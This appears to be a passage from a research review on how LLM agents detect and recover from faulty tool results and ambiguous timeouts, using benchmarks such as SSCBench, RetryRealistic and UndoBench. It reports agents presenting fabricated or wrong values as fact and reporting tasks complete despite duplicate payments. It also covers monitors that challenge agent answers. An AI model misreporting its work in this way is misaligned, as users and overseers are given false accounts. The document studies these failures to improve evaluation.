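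A one-line disclaimer that the tool can be wrong helped the weaker models a lot. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Sun and colleagues also gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result without giving the right answer. Half of the results were correct. With no disclaimer, GPT-4 judged 92% of all the results correctly, and the larger models rejected most wrong results even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. So models could often recognise an error they would have copied while solving the problem.

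These models are long outdated, and arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because a model can redo the sum. An agent that looks up fares with a flight search tool cannot work out the correct fare on its own.

### Error messages and wrong values in the same tasks

Kraishan compared silent and explicit faults in longer tasks, with a median of five user turns. The six models tested were the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each model ran 24 tasks twice without faults and twice with each of four faults, for 240 runs per model. Extra runs of the two Claude models with a modified prompt bring the total to 1,920. In the silent fault, the tool returned a result with the right type and shape but the wrong content, such as a number moved by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

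| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 273 | 91.2% |
| Unknown-parameter error | 284 | 91.2% |
| Wrong value, no error | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three explicit faults 91.3% of the time overall, and almost equally often for each, even though the faults call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result.

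The 58.8% overstates how well agents detect silent faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they would have raised the same share of false alarms in the fault runs anyway, the share of silent faults they really detected is

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

The same correction gives 88% for explicit faults, so it widens the gap.

Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to detect. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look ordinary. The experiment doesn't separate these cases, so the 41% of silent faults that agents missed can't all be attributed to carelessness.

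Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models in 450 pairs of fault runs, matched by model family, task and fault. The reasoning versions noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from −9.3 to +4.5, so there was no clear difference. These results combine all four faults, not just the silent one, and come from only three model pairs. Qwen3 had the largest gap in noticing, at 16.6 points, while DeepSeek's gap of 4 points could be chance. Models were counted as noticing a problem only if they wrote about it, which could put reasoning models at a disadvantage if they did their checking in hidden reasoning.

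Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Runs with a missing tool matched a clean run 39.9% of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. The rates for timeouts, rejected parameters and wrong values were all between 59% and 61%, which is within ordinary variation.

Among runs with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed the fault had about 1.5 times the odds of recovering. This link was weaker, and could be chance, once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% for agents that noticed and 55.7% for those that didn't, are misleading because the silent fault was the hardest to notice but had little effect on the final state.

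### Why the end state can be right when the answer is wrong

A wrong value affects the end state only if it changes something the agent does. In the Lisbon booking, the true fares are 212, 187 and 240 euros, and the agent has to book the cheapest flight. Suppose the search returns one wrong fare and the agent treats it as correct.

| Altered fare | Flight booked | Booking database | Message to Ana Reis |
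|---|---|---|---|
| 187 becomes 157 | The 187-euro flight | Correct | Wrong price |
| 212 becomes 169 | The 212-euro flight | Wrong | Wrong flight and wrong price |
| 240 becomes 290 | The 187-euro flight | Correct | Correct, unless it lists every fare |

An end-state check catches the error only when the altered fare makes the agent choose another flight. Kraishan's 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values is not reassuring, because it measures what agents did to the environment but not what they told the user.

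Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, ran two DeepSeek V4 models on ToolMaze tasks with eight kinds of fault, based on a published list of silent failures in a deployed agent system. Wrong values carried into later work in about one in five of the runs where they could be traced. About two thirds of those runs still passed the completion check.

An evaluator can catch these errors by recording the true and false values and searching for the false one in later tool calls and the final message. A match doesn't show how serious the mistake was, however. For example, the tool that holds the seat might return the true fare of 187 euros before the agent writes to Ana Reis. An agent that has seen both fares and still reports 157 has made a worse mistake than one that saw only 157.

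### Evidence the agent could have found and evidence it saw

He and colleagues built SSCBench around this difference. Every case in the benchmark has some normal way for the agent to find out that the value is false before using it. Whether the agent actually does so varies from run to run. He and colleagues therefore record two moments in each run:

- T_E, the step at which the agent has seen everything it needs to refute the false value
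- T_S, the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or a call

The evidence arrives in time if T_E comes before T_S, late if T_E comes after T_S, and never if the run contains no such evidence. Looking a fact up again to check it doesn't count as using it.

The evidence must also be enough to show the agent that the answer is wrong. In one fault, the tool returns the wrong option for an item in a shop order. The shop's product record lists the valid options, but the agent can use it to detect the error only after identifying the product. An evaluator who counted every related lookup as a warning would blame agents for ignoring evidence they didn't yet have.

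The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, in the airline and retail settings of τ-bench. The 1,191 runs with faults cover five models, and each model's runs include only tasks it had first solved without a fault. The main analysis uses one run per model per case.

Two of the faults give the clearest examples of agents using a wrong value despite evidence against it, because that evidence is in the same tool response as the value. One fault moves the return flight of a round trip to an earlier date, which the outbound flight in the same record contradicts. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. The other changes the payment type but leaves the payment identifier intact, and agents relied on the false type in 89 of 150 runs.

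In the fourth fault, a reservation change is blocked but the tool reports that it succeeded. The agent can discover this only by reading the reservation again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence that the change had failed arrived in time in 17 of those 101 runs, arrived late in 27, and never appeared in 57.

| Claim | Runs that support it |
|---|---|
| Agents relied on a false report of success | 101 of 141 |
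| They relied on it, and the run revealed the truth at some point | 44 of 141 |
| They relied on it after seeing evidence against it | 17 of 141 |
| They relied on it and never saw any evidence against it | 57 of 141 |

Agents ignored the evidence in about a sixth of the 101 runs. In most of the 101, the agent either failed to check or checked only after telling the user that the change was made.

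How often agents checked in time depended heavily on the model:

| Model | In time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's flash model | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

These counts include runs in which the agent didn't rely on the false report. In total, agents saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 runs and still relied on the false report in 17 of them (30%). In the other 84 runs, they didn't see it in time and always relied on the false report. At least 13 of the 17 cases came from DeepSeek's flash model, so this fault offers little evidence that models in general disregard a contradiction they have already seen.

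A model that checks more may also be more careful in other ways, so the counts alone can't show that checking prevents the error. A paired experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence. They removed a cue that led agents to read the reservation back, and compared 115 runs with and without the cue. Without it, the number of runs in which the agent had evidence in time fell from 54 to none, and the number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

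The agent's last message can also be misleading. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end. Of the 17 that saw it in time and relied on the report anyway, 14 still stood by it. A scorer that reads only the last message would pass most of the late group, even though those agents had already given the user false information or acted on it.

Model judges struggle most with runs in which evidence against the false value never appears. He and colleagues adapted AgentRx, a system that uses a language model to diagnose failed runs, and told it what contradiction to look for. Among runs in which agents relied on a false value, it identified 93% when the evidence appeared in time, 90% when it appeared late, and 9% when it never appeared. If the transcript contains no contradiction, the judge has little more information than the agent had. An evaluator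 can avoid this problem by giving the judge the true value.

### From noticing an error to correcting the answer

Agents in SSCBench choose their own path, so they reach the fault with different histories. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes that difference by starting every model partway through the same recorded run. The runs come from nine e-commerce workflows, such as recommending a product or summarising a live sales broadcast. At each of 167 points in these runs, *RITE* has three versions of a tool result: the correct value, a plausible wrong value and a visible failure. The model then continues freely and can recover from the fault by repeating the original call, which returns the correct value.

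The test covered ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 77% of runs when the tool returned the correct value, 51% when it failed visibly and 40% when it returned a wrong value. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 72%, 53% and 36%. The other eight models kept a smaller share of their normal success rate when the value was wrong, between 35% and 43%.

The models noticed the wrong value in only 21 to 34% of runs. This is well below the 58.8% in Kraishan's experiment, but Zhang and colleagues count an agent as noticing only if it also acts to check the value. Their agents also inherited the value from a run they hadn't carried out, which may have made them less likely to question it.

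Agents often failed even after noticing a problem. They succeeded in 66% of runs when they repeated the original call and 39% when they didn't. In one run that failed despite a repeated call, Qwen3.6-35B fetched the correct start and end times for a broadcast and used them to collect viewers' comments. But it found no labels for the opening stage, assumed the stage lasted ten minutes, and so picked the wrong comment as the last one.

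The kind of error also made a large difference. Models kept 18% of their normal success rate when the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, and 61% when it was a similar but incorrect product or person. A wrong category often looks wrong only in context. If a profile tool lists "blockchain" as the main interest of someone who watches local football, "blockchain" is a valid label, so an agent has to compare it with the viewing history to see the problem.

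Zhang and colleagues then had three of the models stop before using each tool result and consider whether it needed checking. All three noticed more errors and repeated the original call more often. GLM-5.2 repeated it more than three times as often. Success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

The success rates are probably all too low. Human raters accepted 89 of 100 sampled answers, while the model judge accepted 69 because it required evidence for every important claim. The same judge graded all three versions, so the differences between their success rates are more reliable than the rates. The test also covers only errors that a repeated call would fix. If the profile tool had returned "blockchain" every time, the agent would have needed another source.

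### Wrong answers presented as fact

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* looks at what the user finally receives. In its test environment, RetryRealistic, agents work with real files, databases, a command shell and a local web server, so a refused file produces a genuine operating system error. It has eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 tasks, and every task has another way to reach the answer. Four agents each completed 525 runs with faults, for a total of 2,100.

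A model judge compared each final answer with the known correct one and labeled it "correct", "fabricated" or "honest failure". Fabricated answers stated wrong or unsupported values, while honest failures reported a problem or gave no result.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
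| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about equally often, but Claude Haiku 4.5 presented a wrong answer as fact more than three times as often. The results don't include rates for runs without injected faults, so the faults may not have caused some of the wrong answers, especially those from the small Llama model.

The worst fault was an incomplete result with no warning, which led agents to fabricate answers in 38.3% of runs. In one such run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When agents were refused permission, they fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

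"Fabricated" is a harsh word for the revenue error, because the agent added up the rows it had without knowing that others were missing. The same label also covers the quite different case of inventing a figure after a tool returns no answer. The 38.3% fabrication rate may also understate the danger of incomplete results, since the fault never fired in 17 of the 324 runs and changed nothing in another 84. If all the fabricated answers came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate there would be 56%.

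To test whether the content of the result was responsible, the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Misleading partial data led to fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 19.8% for an empty result and 16.0% for an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that believable partial data does more harm than no data.

In "silent ingestion", an agent accepts bad data on first sight and builds on it. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. The evidence that retrying protects against fabrication is weaker. On lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. But a silent fault gives an agent no visible error to retry, so many of the runs with the most tempting data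 fall into the low-retry group automatically.

Written reasoning seemed to help in this experiment. When the agents acted without writing out their thoughts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% for incomplete results. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults, but both findings can hold. Kraishan compared what separately trained models wrote about a tool result, while this experiment compared the final answers of the same agents with and without written reasoning. Together, the findings suggest that some reasoning before acting is useful, but they don't show that a reasoning model is safer.

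### Retries, warnings and automatic checks

An automatic retry does little for a silent fault because it starts only when the tool reports an error. Mazumder and Lia show this with AgentCheck. Their 120 scenarios include ten for each type of fault, and the table gives the number that Llama 3.3 70B passed with and without automatic retries.

| Fault | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
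| Timeout | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Refused permission | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Out-of-date data | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Contradictory data | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty result | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Small differences in these results mean little, since the same agent passed five of the permission scenarios instead of three in another set of runs without retries. The timeout result is much too large to come from that variation, but it depends on the injected fault clearing after one call. The permission result presumably does too, since a real refusal would normally recur on every retry.

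Out-of-date data was difficult for stronger models as well. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, labelled with the year. Three of the five agent set-ups presented this figure as current. The other two noticed the year and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. On average, the five set-ups passed 92% of the scenarios with tool errors and 48% of those with bad data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat this pattern as a hypothesis.

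General instructions help less than the calculator experiment suggested. When Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, their detection rate for silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In RetryRealistic, an instruction never to make up a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but most of the drop came after explicit errors. For incomplete results, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think it is breaking the rule.

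RetryRealistic also tests a monitor, a stronger model with some fixed checks, that watches each agent and challenges its final answer. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when results were incomplete. Its step-by-step supervision began only after an error, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete results. It also checked that the figures in an answer came from tool results, but this couldn't help much because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

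Panthi and Abdelfattah's software checks each result as it arrives, using simple rules learned from clean runs, such as that a price is always positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. When a result breaks a rule, the software adds a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note. On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notes produced the gain that Woo and colleagues cite, from 10.9% to 28.1%.

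The list of tools accounts for most of that gain. In a follow-up with 114 pairs of runs, a note that warned of a problem without naming any tools did no better than no note. Adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points, while describing the fault precisely made no measurable difference compared with a general warning. Agents in ToolMaze seem to need the names of other tools to try at least as much as they need a warning that something is wrong.

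Such rules can catch only the faults they describe. When Panthi and Abdelfattah asked someone who hadn't seen the types of rule to write new faults from the incident list, detection fell to about 46%. For one model, the software caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text. In the Lisbon search, a rule that fares must be positive would stop a fare of −187 euros but let through an incorrect fare of 157 euros.

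## How is recovery judged when the failed call may have changed something?

Unlike a failed flight search, a failed payment may not be safe to repeat, because the money may already have moved and the error often doesn't show whether it did. To judge the agent's recovery, a scorer has to know how many times the change happened, as well as whether the task was completed.

### One timeout, several possible histories

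Suppose the agent in the Lisbon booking has to charge Ana Reis's card 187 euros before confirming the flight. It calls the payment tool and gets a timeout. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the request never reached the payment service, or the service charged the card but its reply never reached the agent.

If the payment request never arrived, the agent is right to retry it, so that Ana Reis pays 187 euros and the booking can go ahead. If the request arrived but the reply was lost, a retry charges her again, and she has paid 374 euros for one seat. The agent could instead assume that the payment went through, but if the request was lost, nobody has paid.

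A server error can be just as ambiguous. Stripe, a payments company, tells developers in *Advanced error handling* to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 as unknown, because the operation may have had effects despite the error.

Strong models handle the simplest version of this problem well. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and deployment. When a write had taken effect but the agent got a timeout, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. After a misleading 500 error, they repeated it in 8%. Two weaker models did so in 18% and 47% of runs. Every task ended with a request to perform each action exactly once. In a comparison of six models, removing that request raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved.

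In a third history, the service is still working on the request when the agent stops waiting. The six strongest models Li tested created duplicates in 56% of these runs, even though they checked first.

### What a read-back check guarantees

In a read-back check, the agent or the harness reads the affected record before deciding whether to repeat a write. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that does this after every ambiguous error. The wrapper reports success if the change is there, sends the call again if it is absent, and waits and checks again if the result is unclear. The check has to cover the whole change. For example, a test that only looks for an invoice row would accept a row with no amount.

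Reading the record before repeating a write prevents duplicates only if the record is up to date. Some services don't show a new entry in their search results until minutes after creating it. Among Li's runs where the reply was lost and the agent made this check, duplicates occurred in 13.4% when the record lagged and 0.8% when it didn't.

No check can reveal a charge that hasn't happened yet, and Li proves that this limits every strategy based on checking alone. If a payment request never executes, an agent that always completes the task must send the payment again by some time T. If the request instead executes after a delay longer than T, the agent sees exactly the same thing up to time T, so it sends the payment again and both charges go through.

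Waiting solves this only when the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84% of runs exactly right and took about 50 simulated minutes per run.

An unreliable way to check whether a write went through can be worse than none. The strongest models Li tested duplicated 28% to 31% of writes that they could read back but not safely repeat, compared with 13% of writes they could not check. When they had no check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

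### What an idempotency key guarantees

An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to a write. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. According to *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of Stripe's API works this way and rejects a retry that uses the same key with different parameters. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours. Once it deletes a key, a retry can create a second charge.

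*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft web standard, proposes similar rules for any service. A retry that arrives while the first request is still running should get a 409 error, and one that reuses a key with different content should get a 422.

The table shows how many times Ana Reis pays in each history, assuming that the payment record is up to date.

| The agent's next step | Request never arrived | Charge made, reply lost | Charge still in progress |
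|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the payment blindly | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assumes it went through | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks once, repeats if it finds nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats it with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The key works in all three cases, but only if the first request included it, the retry reuses it and the service honours it. When Li let agents attach a key to any write, they retried 432 delayed writes with the original key and created no duplicates. Of 56 other retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% created a duplicate. Twice, an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries created duplicates.

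Sah and colleagues derive each key in UndoBench from the task and the call's arguments, so an agent that crashes and restarts gets the same key again. But two deliberate, identical payments in one task, such as 187 euros for each of two seats, would count as one.

### "Idempotency Is Not Recovery"

An idempotency key can prevent a second charge, but the agent may still not know whether the first one went through. If the first request returned a 500 error, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the same 500 to each retry with that key, even if the first request charged the card, so the agent still has to look up the payment.

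*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measures this gap without live agents. Xu collected 96 responses from a GLM model and a DeepSeek model on 24 constructed cases, then replayed the proposed actions through several versions of an agent runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Each action added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or moved a case from one state to another. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and used a log separate from the runtime's own records to count the changes that actually occurred.

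Xu injected ten kinds of fault. Five occur around the change itself:

- a crash after the runtime reserves the action
- a crash just before the change
- a lost or delayed reply after the change
- a crash after the change but before the runtime records it
- a failure to record that the action is complete

The other five are invalid authorisation, a failure to save evidence of the action, a pause or forced stop, a repeated request, and tampering with the saved evidence.

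The full runtime records each action before sending it, attaches a key that the service honours, and reconciles after a failure by checking with the service whether the change happened. Three simpler versions have none of these features, and a fourth lacks only reconciliation. Xu compared the versions in a follow-up experiment with lost and delayed replies. The table gives the Linux results, out of 100 trials per version.

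| Runtime | Change happened more than once | Outcome left unknown | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without reconciliation, the runtime never repeated a change, but it also never determined whether the change had happened. In the Lisbon booking, Ana Reis would pay once, but the agent couldn't confirm her flight or tell her whether she had paid.

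The main experiment gave a similar result. Across crashes after the change and repeated requests, the full version repeated none of 200 changes, while each simpler version repeated 117. When Xu removed the runtime's record of planned and completed actions, along with related features, successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

In 34 trials, the simpler versions did not repeat a change after a lost or delayed reply. All 34 involved moving a case between states, and the service rejected the second request because it checks a case's current state before moving it. An evaluator who tested only actions like this would conclude that blind retries are harmless.

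The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and when it couldn't save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu's splits of 0 and 100 reflect how the code handles a small set of replayed actions, so they are good evidence of what each mechanism does, but they don't measure how often a live agent would try to reconcile.

### UndoBench's results by fault point

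UndoBench adds live models and faults that occur halfway through a change. It has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in eight areas, including payments, messaging and databases. Sah and colleagues report results on 12 workflows held back for testing.

They define five points at which a fault can occur: before the change, during it, after it but before the reply, after the reply but before the agent saves its progress, and while the agent is undoing something. They tested the first three. The direct comparison uses four workflows that can fail at all three, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 as the agents. The percentages are conditional recovery rates, which count only tasks that the agent completed in the paired clean run.

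| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After it, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local record of actions | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Read-back before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

When the fault comes before the change, the recovery method makes no difference, because repeating the call is safe. Across all 12 workflows, plain retries recovered 78% of tasks when the fault came before the change and 21% when it came just after. An evaluator who injected only faults that come before the change would miss most of the risk.

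A fault during the change is the hardest case. Reading back the state helped only in a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new version of the service already existed and only had to direct traffic to it. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further step. In a storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again. An agent needs to be able to both detect and repair a half-finished change.

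Keys look weak in the table because none of these four services accepts them, and only three of the 12 test workflows have services that do. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all 12 accept keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, and there were no duplicates in the 960 runs with a fault. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool.

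The high score for read-back should be treated with caution. A breakdown by task shows that seven of the 12 workflows gave the agent no way to check whether the change had happened. In those workflows the method didn't retry, and the scorer counted each case as a recovery. Not retrying was correct only because the change had already happened every time. If the request had been lost, not retrying would have left the task undone. Yet when the fault came before the change, the method still recovered 77% of tasks across the 12 workflows, which it could hardly have done by never retrying. The error probably contained some sign of whether the change had happened, which a real timeout wouldn't.

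### What the scorer has to check

These results suggest four checks, which the scorer can make from the service's own log of changes and the agent's final message.

| Check | In the Lisbon booking | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The task is done | Ana Reis has paid and has a confirmed seat | Assuming that a lost payment request went through |
| It happened once | One charge in the whole run | A second charge, even if the agent refunds it |
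| Nothing is half-finished | No payment without a booking, and no leftover hold | A stop between payment and confirmation |
| The report is accurate | The message matches the log, or admits that the outcome is unknown | "You have paid 187 euros" after two charges |

The second check requires the full history, because an end-state check can miss a duplicate that the agent later cancelled. For each required change, Li counts how often it happened during the run (x) and how many copies remain at the end (ℓ). If the task requires r copies, the change is complete when ℓ ≥ r, and it happened the right number of times only if x ≤ r as well. If the task requires one charge (r = 1), a double charge with one refund has x = 2 and ℓ = 1, so it passes the first check but fails the second.

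The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the log. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate in Li's main experiment. In 80% of the 1,279, they also listed no action as uncertain.

An agent can also pass a single run by luck. If the payment request never arrived, a blind retry passes all four checks, even though the agent could not have known it was safe. Liu and colleagues therefore score whether the evidence justified a retry, then replay the agent's decision in each of the three histories. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with a valid key available and an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". It reused the valid key in 10 decisions, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. Of the 120 replays, 41 ended in complete recovery, but 11 of those came from unjustified retries in the history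 where retrying was harmless.

Counting only duplicates has the opposite flaw, because an agent that never retries creates none. With two other labels for the invalid key, Luna created no duplicates, but it recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions with one label and only 22 of 40 with the other.

An evaluator with live agents can get much of the same protection by running each task in both histories with the same error text. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks. The models completed 70 of 180 runs with no ambiguous error, 67 when the change had taken effect, and 14 when it hadn't. Testing only the history in which the change had taken effect would have made recovery look nearly perfect. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried. *FinalityBench*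 (2026) applies the same idea to payments, with pairs of cases that look identical when the agent must decide but have opposite right answers. An agent that guesses does well on one case and badly on the other, which lowers its average score.

### How a completion score rewards unsafe retries

Suppose the three payment histories are equally common and a scorer checks only that Ana Reis has paid. An agent that retries blindly scores 100%, the same as one that retries with the original key, although it charges her twice in two of the three histories. An agent that assumes the payment went through never charges her twice, but it scores 67% and so ranks below the agent that retries blindly.

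Li's experiments show the same effect with four real models. A harness that automatically repeated failed calls up to three times, as many client libraries do, duplicated the action whenever a reply was lost, before the model saw an error. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, while task completion stayed at about 100%. Automatic retries also cut the average number of tool calls from 8.7 to 6.6 and average simulated time from 1.7 to 0.7 minutes, because the agents no longer stopped to check. A benchmark that scored completion and efficiency would have ranked this harness above all eight alternatives.

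## How much of the score comes from the model, and how much from the software around it?

A recovery score measures a model together with its harness, the software around it. The harness may retry a failed call before the model sees any error. If the harness passes the error on, it determines the error's wording and position in the conversation. In one experiment, a single automatic retry nearly doubled a model's successes. In another, four quite different harnesses running the same models gave almost the same results.

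### Retries the model never sees

Several agent frameworks have features for handling failed tool calls, which Woo and colleagues list in their review of earlier work.

| Software | What it does after a tool fails | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's tool-retry add-on | Repeats the call | No error, if a retry succeeds |
| Google ADK's Reflect-and-Retry plugin | Allows up to three retries | Guidance that asks it to reflect on the failure |
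| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns the exception into text, using a function the developer can replace | That text |
| Claude Code | Lets a user's script add context | The error and the added context |

Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features as of October 2026.

A fully automatic retry can remove transient faults from a test. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, and the harness retries up to r times, the share of calls that return an error to the model is

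p^(r + 1)

If each call fails independently with probability 0.1 and the harness doesn't retry, a run of 50 calls almost always contains an error. If the harness retries up to three times, only one call in 10,000 returns an error to the model, and the chance of seeing one in 50 calls is about 0.5%. A single retry completely hides a fault that clears after one call. Permanent faults still get through, so retries change which kinds of fault the model is tested on.

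This happens only if the injector sits between the retry code and the tool. If it sits between the model and the retry code, the retry code cannot handle the failure. The same framework with the same settings can therefore look fragile or robust depending on where the evaluator put the injector.

The scoring rule also determines whether retries by the harness count. ToolMaze passes a run with a transient fault only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. Woo and colleagues point out that an agent whose harness does the retrying therefore fails, even if it completes the task. A check of only the end state would pass the same run.

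AgentFaultBench shows how much one retry can change a comparison between models. In an early experiment, Gupta gave agents six tasks in GitLab and rejected some of their changes with a rate limit of one or five seconds. The basic harness waited for the limit to clear, and a second version also repeated the rejected call once. The table counts runs that ended with the right files and issues.

| Model | Basic harness | With one automatic retry |
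|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41 of 48 | 47 of 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

GPT-4.1 is well ahead of GPT-4o mini with the basic harness, but adding the retry eliminates the gap. Under AgentFaultBench's stricter criterion, which also requires certain checks and a correctly formatted final report, the retry raises GPT-4o mini from 21 successes to 46 and GPT-4.1 from 34 to 37, reversing their order. These models are old and the tasks are simple, but the retry would have the same effect on any model that tends to give up after a rate limit.

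### Recovery without a model

Suresh Babu and Agrawal's self-healing orchestrator matches its response to the class of failure. It can repair an argument, fetch fresh data or switch to an equivalent tool. It then checks the result, and stops after a fixed number of attempts.

Their main benchmark uses a fixed program instead of a live model to carry out each task's plan, and covers six fault rates including zero. A workflow with no recovery completed 70.1% of runs, compared with 94.5% for plain retries, 93.8% for replanning from scratch, and 98.8% for the self-healing orchestrator. Model ability therefore played no part in the gap of almost 29 points between the lowest and highest scores.

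Plain retries account for 24 of those points. The orchestrator's diagnosis matters more when faults are frequent. At the two highest fault rates, the orchestrator completed 97.3% of runs, compared with 86.7% for plain retries. Across runs with a nonzero fault rate, removing the part that classifies failures lowered the orchestrator's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%.

It is harder to tell how much a capable model would gain from this. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also ran 90 tests with a live model, and all three recovery methods completed every test. An orchestrator's diagnosis may be unnecessary when the model can diagnose a failure itself, but these tasks were too easy to show whether that is true.

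### What the harness tells the model

When an error does reach the model, the harness has usually influenced its wording. The OpenAI Agents SDK begins its default message with "An error occurred while running the tool", while MCP's Python library begins with "Error executing tool". These differences may be harmless, but sometimes a harness doesn't report the failure to the model at all.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses interact, describes Kimi K3 trying to move a text box in the image editor GIMP. In two harnesses, it wrote a command that made the program hang. One harness, openJiuwen, cut the command off after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. Kimi K3 then tried something else and completed the task. The other, PI, had no time limit on its shell, so Kimi K3 received nothing to react to and failed. Across ten pairs of runs with the same task and model,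 the model initiated 180 of 192 responses to failures, but success usually depended on whether the harness had returned the failure in a usable form.

The tool's author also influences how error messages are worded. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Many tool authors write for a developer who can, for instance, edit a configuration file or request a new key. An agent may lack the ability or permission to do so, and its attempts to follow the instruction would look like poor recovery.

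A harness can also make a strong model less careful by overstating the protection it provides. Li tested a safety layer that alerted the agent when a write's outcome was unknown, with a message that the layer would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then relied on that check. When a request was still in progress after a timeout, the model asked the human operator for help in 3% of runs, down from 12% without the layer. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the layer's check couldn't detect unfinished requests either.

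### The same error delivered in different ways

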